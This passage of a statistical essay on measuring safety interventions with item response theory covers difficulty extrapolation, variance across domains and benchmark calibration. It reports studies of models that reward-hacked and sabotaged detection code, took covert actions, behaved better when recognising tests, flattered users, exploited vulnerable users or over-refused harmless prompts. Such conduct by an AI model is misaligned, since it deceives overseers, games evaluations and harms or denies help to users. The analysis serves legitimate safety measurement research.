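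On the narrow suite, the slope of −0.5 is 1.5 standard errors from zero, so a test at the 5% level would detect that the effect depends on difficulty only about a third of the time. On the wide suite, the slope is 7.5 standard errors from zero. The same slope also gives a correlation ρ of about −0.15 on the narrow suite and −0.6 on the wide one, so a small correlation on a narrow suite is no reason to assume a constant effect.

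The formula also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the suite. Suppose instead that the effect is 2 − 0.15(b − b̄)². This effect varies by only about 0.05 logits across nearly all the items in the narrow suite, so the fitted line would typically predict an effect of about 2 logits on items 3 logits harder. The true effect there is 0.65. The standard error of 1.0 doesn't include this bias, and adding items of similar difficulty would make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the curvature is 0.8 on the narrow suite and 0.03 on the wide one, compared with a true curvature of 0.15.

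### Separating item-specific effects from chance

A developer who samples one response per item before and after training cannot tell whether the effect differs between items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of a harmful response on each of 100 items. One intervention lowers the chance to 30% on every item. Another lowers it to 10% on half the items and leaves the rest unchanged. In both cases, the developer should expect 35 items to change from harmful to safe, 15 to change from safe to harmful, 15 to stay harmful and 35 to stay safe.

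If the developer samples ten responses per item after training, the first intervention leaves about three harmful responses on a typical item. The second leaves about five on half the items and one on the others. The difference is easy to see over 100 items, although the developer would still misclassify some items.

Measuring the effect on an individual item takes many more responses. If an item's harmful-output rate falls from 50% to 12%, the standard error of its measured effect is about 0.9 logits with 16 responses before training and 16 after, and 0.5 with 64 of each. The spread σ is easier to estimate, because the developer can take the observed variance and subtract the part expected from chance. Sampling noise also makes extrapolation less precise. With 16 responses per item, it would raise the narrow suite's standard error at 3 logits from 1.0 to about 1.4.

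Using the same pre-training responses to measure both difficulty and improvement also creates a false trend. An item that by chance draws many harmful responses before training looks harder than it is, and then appears to improve when the next set of responses is more typical. Suppose item difficulties are centered on the model's safety level with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and the developer estimates them from 64 responses per item. Even if training does nothing, the measured effect will rise by about 0.4 logits for each logit of estimated difficulty. On a suite with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, this false increase is only about 0.05 logits.

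A developer can remove this false slope by using half the untrained model's responses to estimate difficulty and the other half to measure improvement. Error in the difficulty estimates still flattens any real slope, to less than half its true size for the narrow suite in this example. Fitting difficulties and item-specific effects together, as the trial researchers did, avoids treating noisy estimates as exact.

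### Transfer between easy and hard questions

Research on capabilities offers indirect evidence of how training effects vary with difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of more than 4,000 models on each. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained each of seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

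Training improved accuracy most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a Qwen model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on neighbouring groups but poorly on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. On the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest questions made models worse on easy ones.

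The pattern varied between benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one group barely changed performance on the others. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improvements carried over moderately well in Qwen models but mostly did not in Llama models. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues cite this result and suggest that human ratings of difficulty and coarse splits hid the decline in earlier studies.

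Safety training may transfer differently from maths training, because a model that can already refuse might only need to do so more often, whereas solving a harder maths problem may require a skill it lacks. Some of the losses may also have come from overfitting, since each model was trained on only a tenth of a benchmark, which was about 76 questions in the smallest case.

Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, mostly had little relation to which items were hard for models. If the same is true of safety, a developer can't place a new item on the difficulty scale just by reading it, and needs a value of b* as well as a slope to extrapolate.

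### Safety training on the hardest prompts

More direct evidence comes from *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), which sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and scored them with three judge models. Most of the prompts were long role-play requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave no harmful responses to 2,607 prompts and only harmful ones to 5. Of the remaining 2,388 prompts, 115 drew harmful responses at least 80% of the time and 741 did so less than 5% of the time. A rate of one harmful response in 64 and a rate of 80% differ by about 5.5 logits, so prompts from this single source vary widely in difficulty for this model.

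The researchers trained the model to give safe responses to either the hardest half of those 2,388 prompts or a random half. They did the same with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For the versions in the table, they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, to limit unnecessary refusals. They trained comparison models only on ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows harmful-output rates on three test sets and, in brackets, the shift towards safety in logits.

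| Model and training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 11.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 8B, hardest half | 5.1% (0.9) | 2.9% (0.1) | 0.1% (2.4) |
| 8B, random half | 7.9% (0.4) | 4.4% (−0.3) | 0.0% |
| 8B, harmless prompts only | 13.6% (−0.2) | 5.0% (−0.5) | 8.1% (−2.1) |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| 3B, hardest half | 3.4% (2.0) | 1.8% (1.3) | 0.0% |
| 3B, random half | 6.8% (1.2) | 3.8% (0.6) | 1.7% (1.6) |
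| 3B, harmless prompts only | 15.7% (0.3) | 8.2% (−0.3) | 16.6% (−0.8) |

These results don't fit a constant shift well. Training the 8B model on the hardest half shifted it by 0.9 logits on WildJailbreak, 0.1 on WildGuardMix and 2.4 on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. The shift was largest on the set with the lowest starting rate and smallest on the set with the middle starting rate, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the order. The sets also differ in content and style, and converting average rates to log-odds underestimates the shift most on sets with a wide range of difficulty.

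The comparison group's results varied even more across test sets. Training on harmless prompts barely changed the 8B model's rate of harmful outputs on WildJailbreak but raised it sevenfold on ClearHarm. The 3B model became safer on WildJailbreak and less safe on the other two sets. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) similarly found that harmless training could appear to improve or damage safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge.

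Some of these differences may be noise. Gupta and colleagues list only one random seed, and their tables give no standard errors. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training setup. A shift of 0.1 or 0.3 logits from one training run is therefore weak evidence, but a rise from 1.1% to 8.1% is harder to dismiss.

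On WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, training on the hardest half worked better than training on the random half for both models. Training on hard prompts may transfer well to easier ones, but part of the advantage may come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks like an attack, because the models trained on the hardest half also refused more harmless prompts that looked like attacks. For the 8B model, the refusal rate on such prompts from WildJailbreak was 22% before training, 30% after training on the random half, and 49% after training on the hardest half.

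Gupta and colleagues had no group that trained only on the easiest prompts, and they did not break down the test results by prompt difficulty, so their experiment can't show whether gains on easy items carry over to hard ones. They also tested the trained models on only one response per prompt, generated by always taking the most likely next word. Drawing 64 responses to each held-out prompt, from each model before and after training, would allow direct estimates of σ and ρ.

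## Suites that cover a single domain

A developer can use a thousand chat requests for dangerous information to measure precisely how much a safety intervention changed a model's behaviour in chat. The result is only indirect evidence of how much the intervention changed the same model's behaviour as a coding agent. Adding harder or easier requests doesn't solve this, because the effect may differ between domains for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

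### The variance of an average over domains

The model with item-specific effects needs one more term. Let the effect on item i in domain d be

δ + u_d + ζᵢ,

where δ is now the average effect over domains, u_d is the amount by which the effect in domain d departs from that average, and ζᵢ is the item-specific effect within the domain. The standard deviation of u_d is τ (tau), and the standard deviation of ζᵢ is σ. The average effect on m items from one domain varies around δ with variance τ² + σ²/m. Averaging over D unrelated domains, with m items from each, divides this by D:

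Variance = τ²/D + σ²/(Dm).

Adding items to each domain reduces only the second term. The formula leaves out random variation in the responses. A prediction for a single new domain has a larger error because that domain also differs from the average, which adds another τ² to the variance.

The table divides 1,000 items between different numbers of domains, with τ = σ = 1 logit.

| Domains × items in each | SE of the average effect over domains | SE of a prediction for one new domain |
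|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 × 500 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

If the developer measures a shift of 2 logits on 1,000 items from one domain, the 95% interval for the shift in another domain runs from −0.8 to 4.8 logits. Using ten items from each of ten domains would estimate the average effect with an error of 0.33 logits, which is a third of the single-domain error and takes a tenth as many items.

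These figures assume that the developer knows τ, the true spread between domains. Testing one domain gives no estimate of τ, and testing a few gives only a rough one. The 95% interval for τ runs from about half the observed spread to six times it with three domains, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times it with ten. The interval for the average effect must therefore be ±4.3 standard errors with three domains and ±2.3 with ten, instead of the usual ±1.96. A developer who tests one domain and reports the ordinary error bar as the uncertainty about safety in general is assuming that τ is zero.

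New domains cost more than new items, since each may need its own scenarios, tools and scoring rules. If setting up a domain costs C and each item costs c, the most precise suite for a fixed budget has

m = (σ/τ)√(C/c)

items per domain. When σ and τ are equal and a domain costs as much to set up as 100 items, the best number is only ten.

The term τ²/D disappears if the developer makes a claim only about the domains in the suite, much as data noise disappears for a claim about particular items. But then the choice of domains matters a great deal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting benchmark results by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. In its data, sexual content accounts for 5.9% of queries, violence and extremism for 0.8%, hate and toxicity for 0.14%, and self-harm for 0.05%. A suite that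 left out sexual content would therefore miss about 86% of the queries in these four categories. Frequency isn't the only sensible weight, because one harmful answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex.

The formula also assumes the effects in different domains are uncorrelated. If their correlation is r, the first term becomes τ²[1 + (D − 1)r]/D. With r = 0.5 and τ = 1, ten domains leave an error of 0.74 logits, about the same as two uncorrelated ones. So a developer who adds a second benchmark needs to know whether it measures anything the first one doesn't.

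### Which benchmarks measure different things?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took 134 models that had complete results on all eight of their benchmarks and estimated a separate safety level for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three traits explained 77%.

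The first factor, called refusal strictness, includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. Models' safety levels on these two sets have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the opposite end of the same factor, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones, and an average of all the scores would hide this trade-off.

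TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, forms a second factor with Do-Not-Answer, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health-related requests, form a third factor, which the researchers call contextual harm. This factor's correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

A benchmark's stated purpose poorly predicted which factor it fell under. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, yet neither shares a factor with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks score responses, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that search for fixed strings of text instead of using a model as the judge or a learned score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that they can't clearly decide between two and three factors, and that the factor names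 describe patterns in the data but don't establish what the factors are.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fits an item response theory model with several traits at once. Across 100 models and 16 benchmarks, it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Six sets of harmful or jailbreak requests, including HarmBench, correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value. The different number of factors is consistent with the choice of benchmarks, since six of the 16 were reasoning tests and TruthfulQA wasn't included. Ai2 notes that a different selection could produce different dimensions, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

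Scores on two benchmarks that developers use to measure safety correlated strongly with general reasoning ability. The correlation was 0.85 for BBQ, a test of social bias whose scores had almost no correlation with safety. It was −0.89 for WMDP, which scores a model as safe when it fails to give dangerous knowledge. A training change that only made a model worse at reasoning could therefore look like a safety improvement on WMDP and a deterioration on BBQ.

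Spagliardi and colleagues argue that validating one safety benchmark by its agreement with another is ill-posed, because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm. That seems too strong for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which rank models in much the same order. But a correlation between models' safety levels doesn't show that an intervention would change scores on both benchmarks equally. If the training prompts resemble only one benchmark, scores on that one could improve much more, even if the two agreed before. Estimating τ requires measuring the same intervention in several domains.

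### One kind of training, opposite effects

The effect can change sign even between two sets of chat requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school maths problems. The trained model gave far fewer harmful responses than the original on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, but more on 500 BeaverTails requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly malicious. The same judge scored both sets, and the results are averages over four training configurations. Maths training isn't a safety intervention, but a developer who used only one of the sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

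The differences between kinds of misbehaviour are larger. Consistency training teaches a model to behave similarly when prompts or sampling methods vary, without labels for the correct responses. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven consistency methods. Two of the methods pair a plain prompt with a version that contains a misleading cue. One trains the model to give the same response to both prompts, and the other trains its internal activations to match on both. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour and, in brackets, how many of 20 runs improved.

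| Misbehaviour | Matching activations | Matching responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points (20) | −48.5 points (19) |
| Broad misalignment after narrow training | −17.2 points (19) | −17.5 points (19) |
| Relying on spurious patterns in the data | +9.5 points (6) | −13.2 points (14) |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) | +18.8 points (2) | +10.0 points (7) |

A developer who tested the activation method only on reward hacking would have seen an improvement in all 20 runs. But if we treat the four kinds of misbehaviour as a sample of domains, the average change is −11 points, with a standard deviation of 33 points between domains and a 95% interval for the average from −64 to 42 points. More runs in the same four domains would hardly narrow that interval. The standard deviation overstates the variation that one model would show, because each kind of misbehaviour had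 its own set of specially trained models, with different starting rates.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. The cheating models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), but made almost no difference (−0.2 points) in those with it.

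Harmful compliance, which was outside all four domains, also rose as a side effect. The average score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Measuring only reward hacking would not have revealed this.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) looked at whether models learn to exploit vulnerable users. They trained 11 chat models by reinforcement learning in three simulated environments, where another model scored each response by how much the user would like it. Half the users wanted to hear bad advice or their own political views. Larger models learned less harmful exploitation in the environment where the model played a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in those where it gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics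 (0.72).

The therapy and advice environments were similar, so the researchers changed the advice environment step by step to find out why the results differed. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with size. The correlation came close to the one in the therapy environment only after the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how users wrote.

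The reversal concerns model size, despite the paper's title, and model size is an imperfect stand-in for safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues tested safety training more directly only in the therapy environment. There, two models without chat training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little exploitation. It is unclear whether chat training would protect against or encourage exploitation in the other two environments.

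Existing safety benchmarks mostly failed to predict these results. Scores on a jailbreak benchmark correlated only weakly with exploitation in the three environments (between −0.09 and 0.21). With only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to reach significance, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. A sycophancy benchmark did predict exploitation well in the advice environment, where models could succeed by telling users what they wanted to hear.

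### Training in chat and testing in agentic tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) describes safety training that worked in one domain and failed in another. Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When it worked on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

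The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used software tools. A suite of chat requests would have measured a real improvement, and adding more chat requests would only have made the developer more confident that the model was safe. For example, if the shift had been 3 logits in chat and zero in agentic tasks, the estimate of τ from the two domains would be 2.1 logits, about twice the value in the earlier table.

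More varied safety training reduced the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, which suggests that the training prompts were too narrow for the same reason a test suite can be. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the study used closed models and reported few training details, so other researchers can't easily check how general the result is.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI included many kinds of tests from the start. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding important information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which they designed to differ from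 the training data.

The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, or by about 3.6 and 3.5 logits. If the 26 evaluations were unrelated domains and τ were 1 logit, variation between domains would add only 0.2 logits of error to the average effect. The error is probably larger, because the evaluations all test for covert actions and some must resemble each other. They are still much better evidence of a general reduction in covert behaviour than 26 times as many items from one evaluation would be.

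### Models that recognise a test

In the Apollo and OpenAI study, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being tested. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests.

An increase in test recognition can by itself lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the items before training, the measured rate is 8.4%. If it recognises 60% afterwards and nothing else changes, the rate is 5.2%. The developer would report a 38% reduction, although the model still misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real.

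Adding domains doesn't remove this error if the model recognises all of them as tests. Even the widest suite then effectively covers a single domain, that of recognised tests, and the developer can't use it to estimate how differently the model behaves in ordinary use.

The problem is also hard to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried several checks on models they had prompted to be especially cautious during a test. One check flags improbable patterns of responses, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category of harm. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because the responses looked like those of an ordinary, safer model.

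A second check compares the model's estimated safety level with an earlier estimate. It flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item. This works for a model that isn't supposed to have changed. After a safety intervention, the developer expects the safety level to rise, so the check can't distinguish a real improvement from caution that appears only in tests. The researchers add that prompted models may be easier to detect than models that have learned this behaviour in training.

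### Suite prompts in the training data

Contamination occurs when prompts from a suite end up in a model's training data. The model may then learn safe responses to those prompts, and the suite no longer measures how the model behaves on similar prompts it hasn't seen.

If safety training has a true effect of 1 logit and the model starts with 50% harmful responses on a suite, the rate should fall to 27%. But if 30% of the prompts were in the new training data, and the effect on those prompts is 4 logits, the overall rate falls to 19%. The developer then measures a drop of 31 percentage points instead of 23, or 1.4 logits instead of 1, and sampling more responses doesn't remove this bias.

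Contamination can also hide an effect. If the original model had already learned safe responses to the prompts, safety training has little room to improve it. Some published scenarios also come with transcripts of models misbehaving, which a later model could in principle learn to imitate. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict without knowing what the training data contained.

The way researchers build safety benchmarks makes contamination likely. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Once such prompts are public, they can enter training data collected from the internet. The reviewers warn that models may already have seen examples that researchers meant to hold back, and they recommend checking for contamination and designing test sets that resist leakage.

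The most direct check is to write new items of the same kind after the developer has finalized the training data, then compare the effects on old and new items. This needs a fairly large sample. With 100 old and 100 new items, one response per item before and after training, and a shift of about 2 logits, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 0.5 logits, so the check would reliably detect an extra gain on the old items only if it were about 1.5 logits or more.

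New items also help correct a related bias that can occur without leaked prompts. If a developer tries ten equally good training recipes, and each measured reduction has an independent error of 1.5 points, the largest measured reduction will exceed the true one by about 2.3 points on average. Retesting the chosen model on new items removes this bias, but only for the domain those items cover. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained on near-copies of their honeypots, and a separate audit found a failure that new honeypots of the same kind might not have revealed.

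### When more caution is worse

The two-parameter curve assumes that a higher safety level always makes a good response more likely. This is reasonable for blatantly harmful requests, but it fails for a nurse's question about lethal doses, where a reckless model might give dangerous details to anyone and an overcautious one might refuse to help.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a curve for such cases. They distinguish capabilities, of which more is always better, from propensities, which are tendencies that can be too weak or too strong. Each item has an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The probability of a good response is

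P(good) = A / {[1 + exp(−a′(θ − l))] × [1 + exp(−a′(u − θ))]},

where θ is now the strength of the propensity, such as caution. With r as half the width of the band, the other two quantities are

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = [1 + exp(−a′r)]².

The value of A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjusted discrimination a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinitely high, meaning a model can't be too cautious, A becomes 1, a′ becomes a, and the formula reduces to the two-parameter curve of the ordinary safety scale.

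For an item with a = 1 and a band from 0 to 4, a model at θ = 0 gives a good response 54% of the time. The rate is 100% at θ = 2, 54% again at θ = 4, and 4% at θ = 6. Training that raises caution from 0 to 4 therefore leaves the score unchanged even though it greatly changes the model's behaviour, while raising it only to 2 would have been ideal.

If every item in a suite has this same band, a score of 54% fits a reckless model at 0 and an overcautious one at 4 equally well, and adding more items of the same kind can't distinguish them. The developer needs items with different bands, such as blatant requests that any cautious model refuses and harmless ones that only an overcautious model refuses.

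Most measures of harmful output ignore the upper limit. A model that refuses everything has a harmful-output rate of zero and so gets the highest safety estimate the scale allows. The negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard suggests that this is a problem in practice, as do the models of Gupta and colleagues, which became more resistant to attacks but refused more harmless prompts. A developer who reports only the increased resistance makes the intervention look better than it was.

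The two-sided curve doesn't capture every kind of improvement either. A model can learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, so that it refuses more of the first and fewer of the second. A change in caution alone can't produce that result. The developer needs at least two measures, one for harmful responses and one for unnecessary refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks diverge, and justifying the weights used in any combined score.

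So far, evidence for the two-sided curve comes from outside safety testing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push 12 models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated θ followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.9 or higher. But some models barely responded to the prompts, and one had a correlation of only 0.12 on introversion.

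They also tested whether information about propensities improved predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor ranks a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen, adding this information raised that chance by 0.019, a small but statistically significant gain. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

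A language model can estimate an item's band from a written rubric, so the method doesn't require responses from a large pool of models. That would suit a developer who has only two models to compare, but the estimates are rough. Romero, Li and colleagues released rubrics and 8,376 artificial items for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). A second model, which judged the bands without seeing the intended ones, matched both limits of the intended band exactly on 30.5% of the items and came within one step of both on 83.2%.

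Romero and colleagues didn't use the items to measure any AI system, and the 28 propensities don't include refusing harmful requests. Every intended band extends to one end of the scale, so each item tests for either too much or too little of a tendency, not both.

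## Fixed suites with a wider range of difficulty

A developer limited to 100 items must choose their difficulties before knowing how much safer training will make the model. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, the untrained model has θ = 0, and the developer expects training to raise θ to 4. The table shows the standard error of the measured rise for four choices of item difficulties, both when the forecast is right and when it is wrong by 2 logits in either direction.

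| Difficulty of the 100 items | Model reaches θ = 2 | Model reaches θ = 4 | Model reaches θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| All at 2, the expected midpoint | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Half at 0, half at 4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Evenly spaced from −1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

If the model reaches 4 as expected, the last three suites are almost equally good, and the midpoint suite would need only about 130 items to match the best of them. If the model reaches 6, the midpoint suite's error nearly doubles, and it would need about 220 items to match the evenly spaced suite. A wide range of difficulty is therefore useful mainly when we don't know what level the model will reach. It adds little error even if the model only reaches 2, where the evenly spaced suite has an error of 0.39 and the midpoint suite 0.37.

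Each item gives information about both the untrained and the trained model, so the best difficulty is where the sum of the two bell-shaped information curves is highest. If the two models' safety levels are less than about 2.6 logits apart, the sum has a single peak at the midpoint, and the best suite is a narrow one at that difficulty. If the levels are farther apart, the sum has two peaks, and the best suite has half its items near each level.

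More discriminating items have narrower information curves, so splitting them into two groups becomes the better design at a smaller rise, 1.3 logits when a = 2. For a rise from 0 to 4, the standard error is 0.53 with the midpoint suite, 0.26 with the evenly spaced suite and 0.20 with the two-group suite. But items this discriminating give little information in the gap between the two groups. If the model only reaches 2, the two-group suite's standard error doubles to 0.40, while the evenly spaced suite's is 0.25. Even spacing is therefore safer when the items discriminate sharply and the size of the effect is uncertain.

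Two groups also can't show whether the effect of training changes linearly with difficulty, because a straight line fits any two points. A suite with evenly spaced difficulties estimates the slope almost as precisely and can show whether the relationship is curved.

In simulations of human testing, too, a wider range of difficulty made estimates slightly less precise when ability stayed the same and more accurate when it rose. Weiss and Von Minden (2011), in *Measuring Individual Growth With Conventional and Adaptive Tests*, gave simulated test-takers 50-item tests on five occasions. Their ability started near θ = 0 and rose by up to 2.5. Difficulties ran from −0.5 to 0.5 in the narrow tests and from −1 to 1 in the wider ones. For test-takers whose ability never changed, estimates from the most discriminating items had a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the wider tests and 0.21 on the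 narrow ones. For a group whose ability rose to an average of 1.68, estimates based on the number of correct answers averaged 2.20 on the narrow test and 1.88 on the wider one.

The wider tests still failed once test-takers had moved well beyond the tests' range. A different scoring method, based on the fitted curve, reduced the errors in most cases, but its estimates were so consistent that a developer could easily mistake them for accurate ones. In one group with a true average of 2.48, it gave an average of 1.75 on the narrow test, and its estimates varied less than the true levels did. This probably happened because most test-takers had perfect or nearly perfect scores, to which the method assigns similar values.

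*Adaptive Measurement of Individual Change* (Kim-Kang and Weiss, 2008) also found that fixed tests measured change moderately well when the items discriminated sharply and matched the test-taker's level.

### Calibrating the items

The standard errors in the first table assume that the developer knows how hard each item is. Without that knowledge, the developer can use the paired estimate, which compares the number of items that turned safe with the number that turned harmful. On the evenly spaced suite, a rise of 4 logits would turn about 57 items safe and one harmful, which gives a standard error of roughly 1 logit instead of 0.41. Most of a wide suite's precision for large effects therefore depends on calibrating the difficulty of its items.

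To calibrate a suite, researchers search for the safety levels, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded responses of many models most likely. Adding 1 to every safety level and every difficulty leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the discriminations, so researchers have to choose the scale's zero and unit by convention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assumed that safety levels follow a standard normal distribution, which makes one unit about one standard deviation of safety level among the models in their pool. One unit is therefore a larger change in behaviour in a varied pool than in a pool of similar models.

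Discrimination is the hardest quantity to estimate. If every safer model passes an item and every less safe model fails it, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and the estimate of a grows without limit. This is common when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the curve to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked them in the second. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors that pulled extreme values back, they kept 68% and 76%, respectively.

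The loss is a selection effect, because the highest discrimination estimates are high partly by chance. A developer who builds a suite from those items will therefore use estimates that tend to be too high. Training changes an item's log-odds by its discrimination, a, times the rise in θ, so an inflated a makes the estimated rise too small. If the true discriminations are 68% of the fitted ones, a rise of 4 logits appears to be 2.7. The reported standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the interval is too narrow as well as centred on the wrong value. Each half contained at most 96 models, so a fit to the full pool of up to 192 should be more stable.

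Errors in estimated difficulty matter less if they are independent across items. On the evenly spaced suite, an independent error of 0.5 logits in every item's difficulty would barely change the standard error of a 4-logit rise. But if all the items above b = 2 were 0.5 logits harder than the calibration suggested, the measured rise would be about 0.3 logits too small, and adding more items with the same error wouldn't correct this.

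Results on real safety items support the same conclusion. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, calibrated 293 items that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. They drew 40 responses per item from each of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, or about 105,000 responses for the items they kept. When they repeated the fit with one model left out at a time, an item's estimated difficulty typically changed by 0.12 logits, and 5% of the changes exceeded 0.44. The estimated level of the omitted model never changed by more than 0.03, because errors in individual items largely averaged out.

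The shifts were still larger than chance would produce. Across the four kinds of behaviour tested, the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what it would have been if the fitted curve were exactly right. The difficulties therefore depend partly on which models are in the pool. Leaving out one of nine fairly similar models is also a mild test, so a developer who reuses these difficulties for a much larger commercial model has less reason to expect them to hold.

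Calibration is weakest for the items needed to measure a much safer model. Suppose the safety levels of 192 models follow a standard normal distribution. If an item has a difficulty of 5, only about two of the models would respond to it safely. Even if the developer knew the item's discrimination, the standard error of its difficulty would be about 0.7 logits. There is also a 13% chance that no model would respond safely, and the estimated difficulty would then be infinite unless the developer used a prior.

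Researchers usually discard items on which all models behave alike, because these items can't distinguish between the models in the pool. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items because they had no responses or no variation. If some of those items drew harmful responses from every model, they could be the ones a developer needs to measure a future model, but nobody can yet say how hard they are.

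### Linking an old suite to a harder new one

When models reach the ceiling of a suite, developers often replace it with a harder one. Results from the two suites are on different scales until someone links them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes the two kinds of anchor that testing organisations use to link tests, which are items that appear in both and people who take both. A shared set of models is a practical anchor because models can answer every item in both suites, which few people would have time to do.

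A developer who still has the model from before safety training can run both suites on both models and compare them without linking to earlier results. Linking becomes necessary when the older model is no longer available or when the developer wants to follow many versions over several years.

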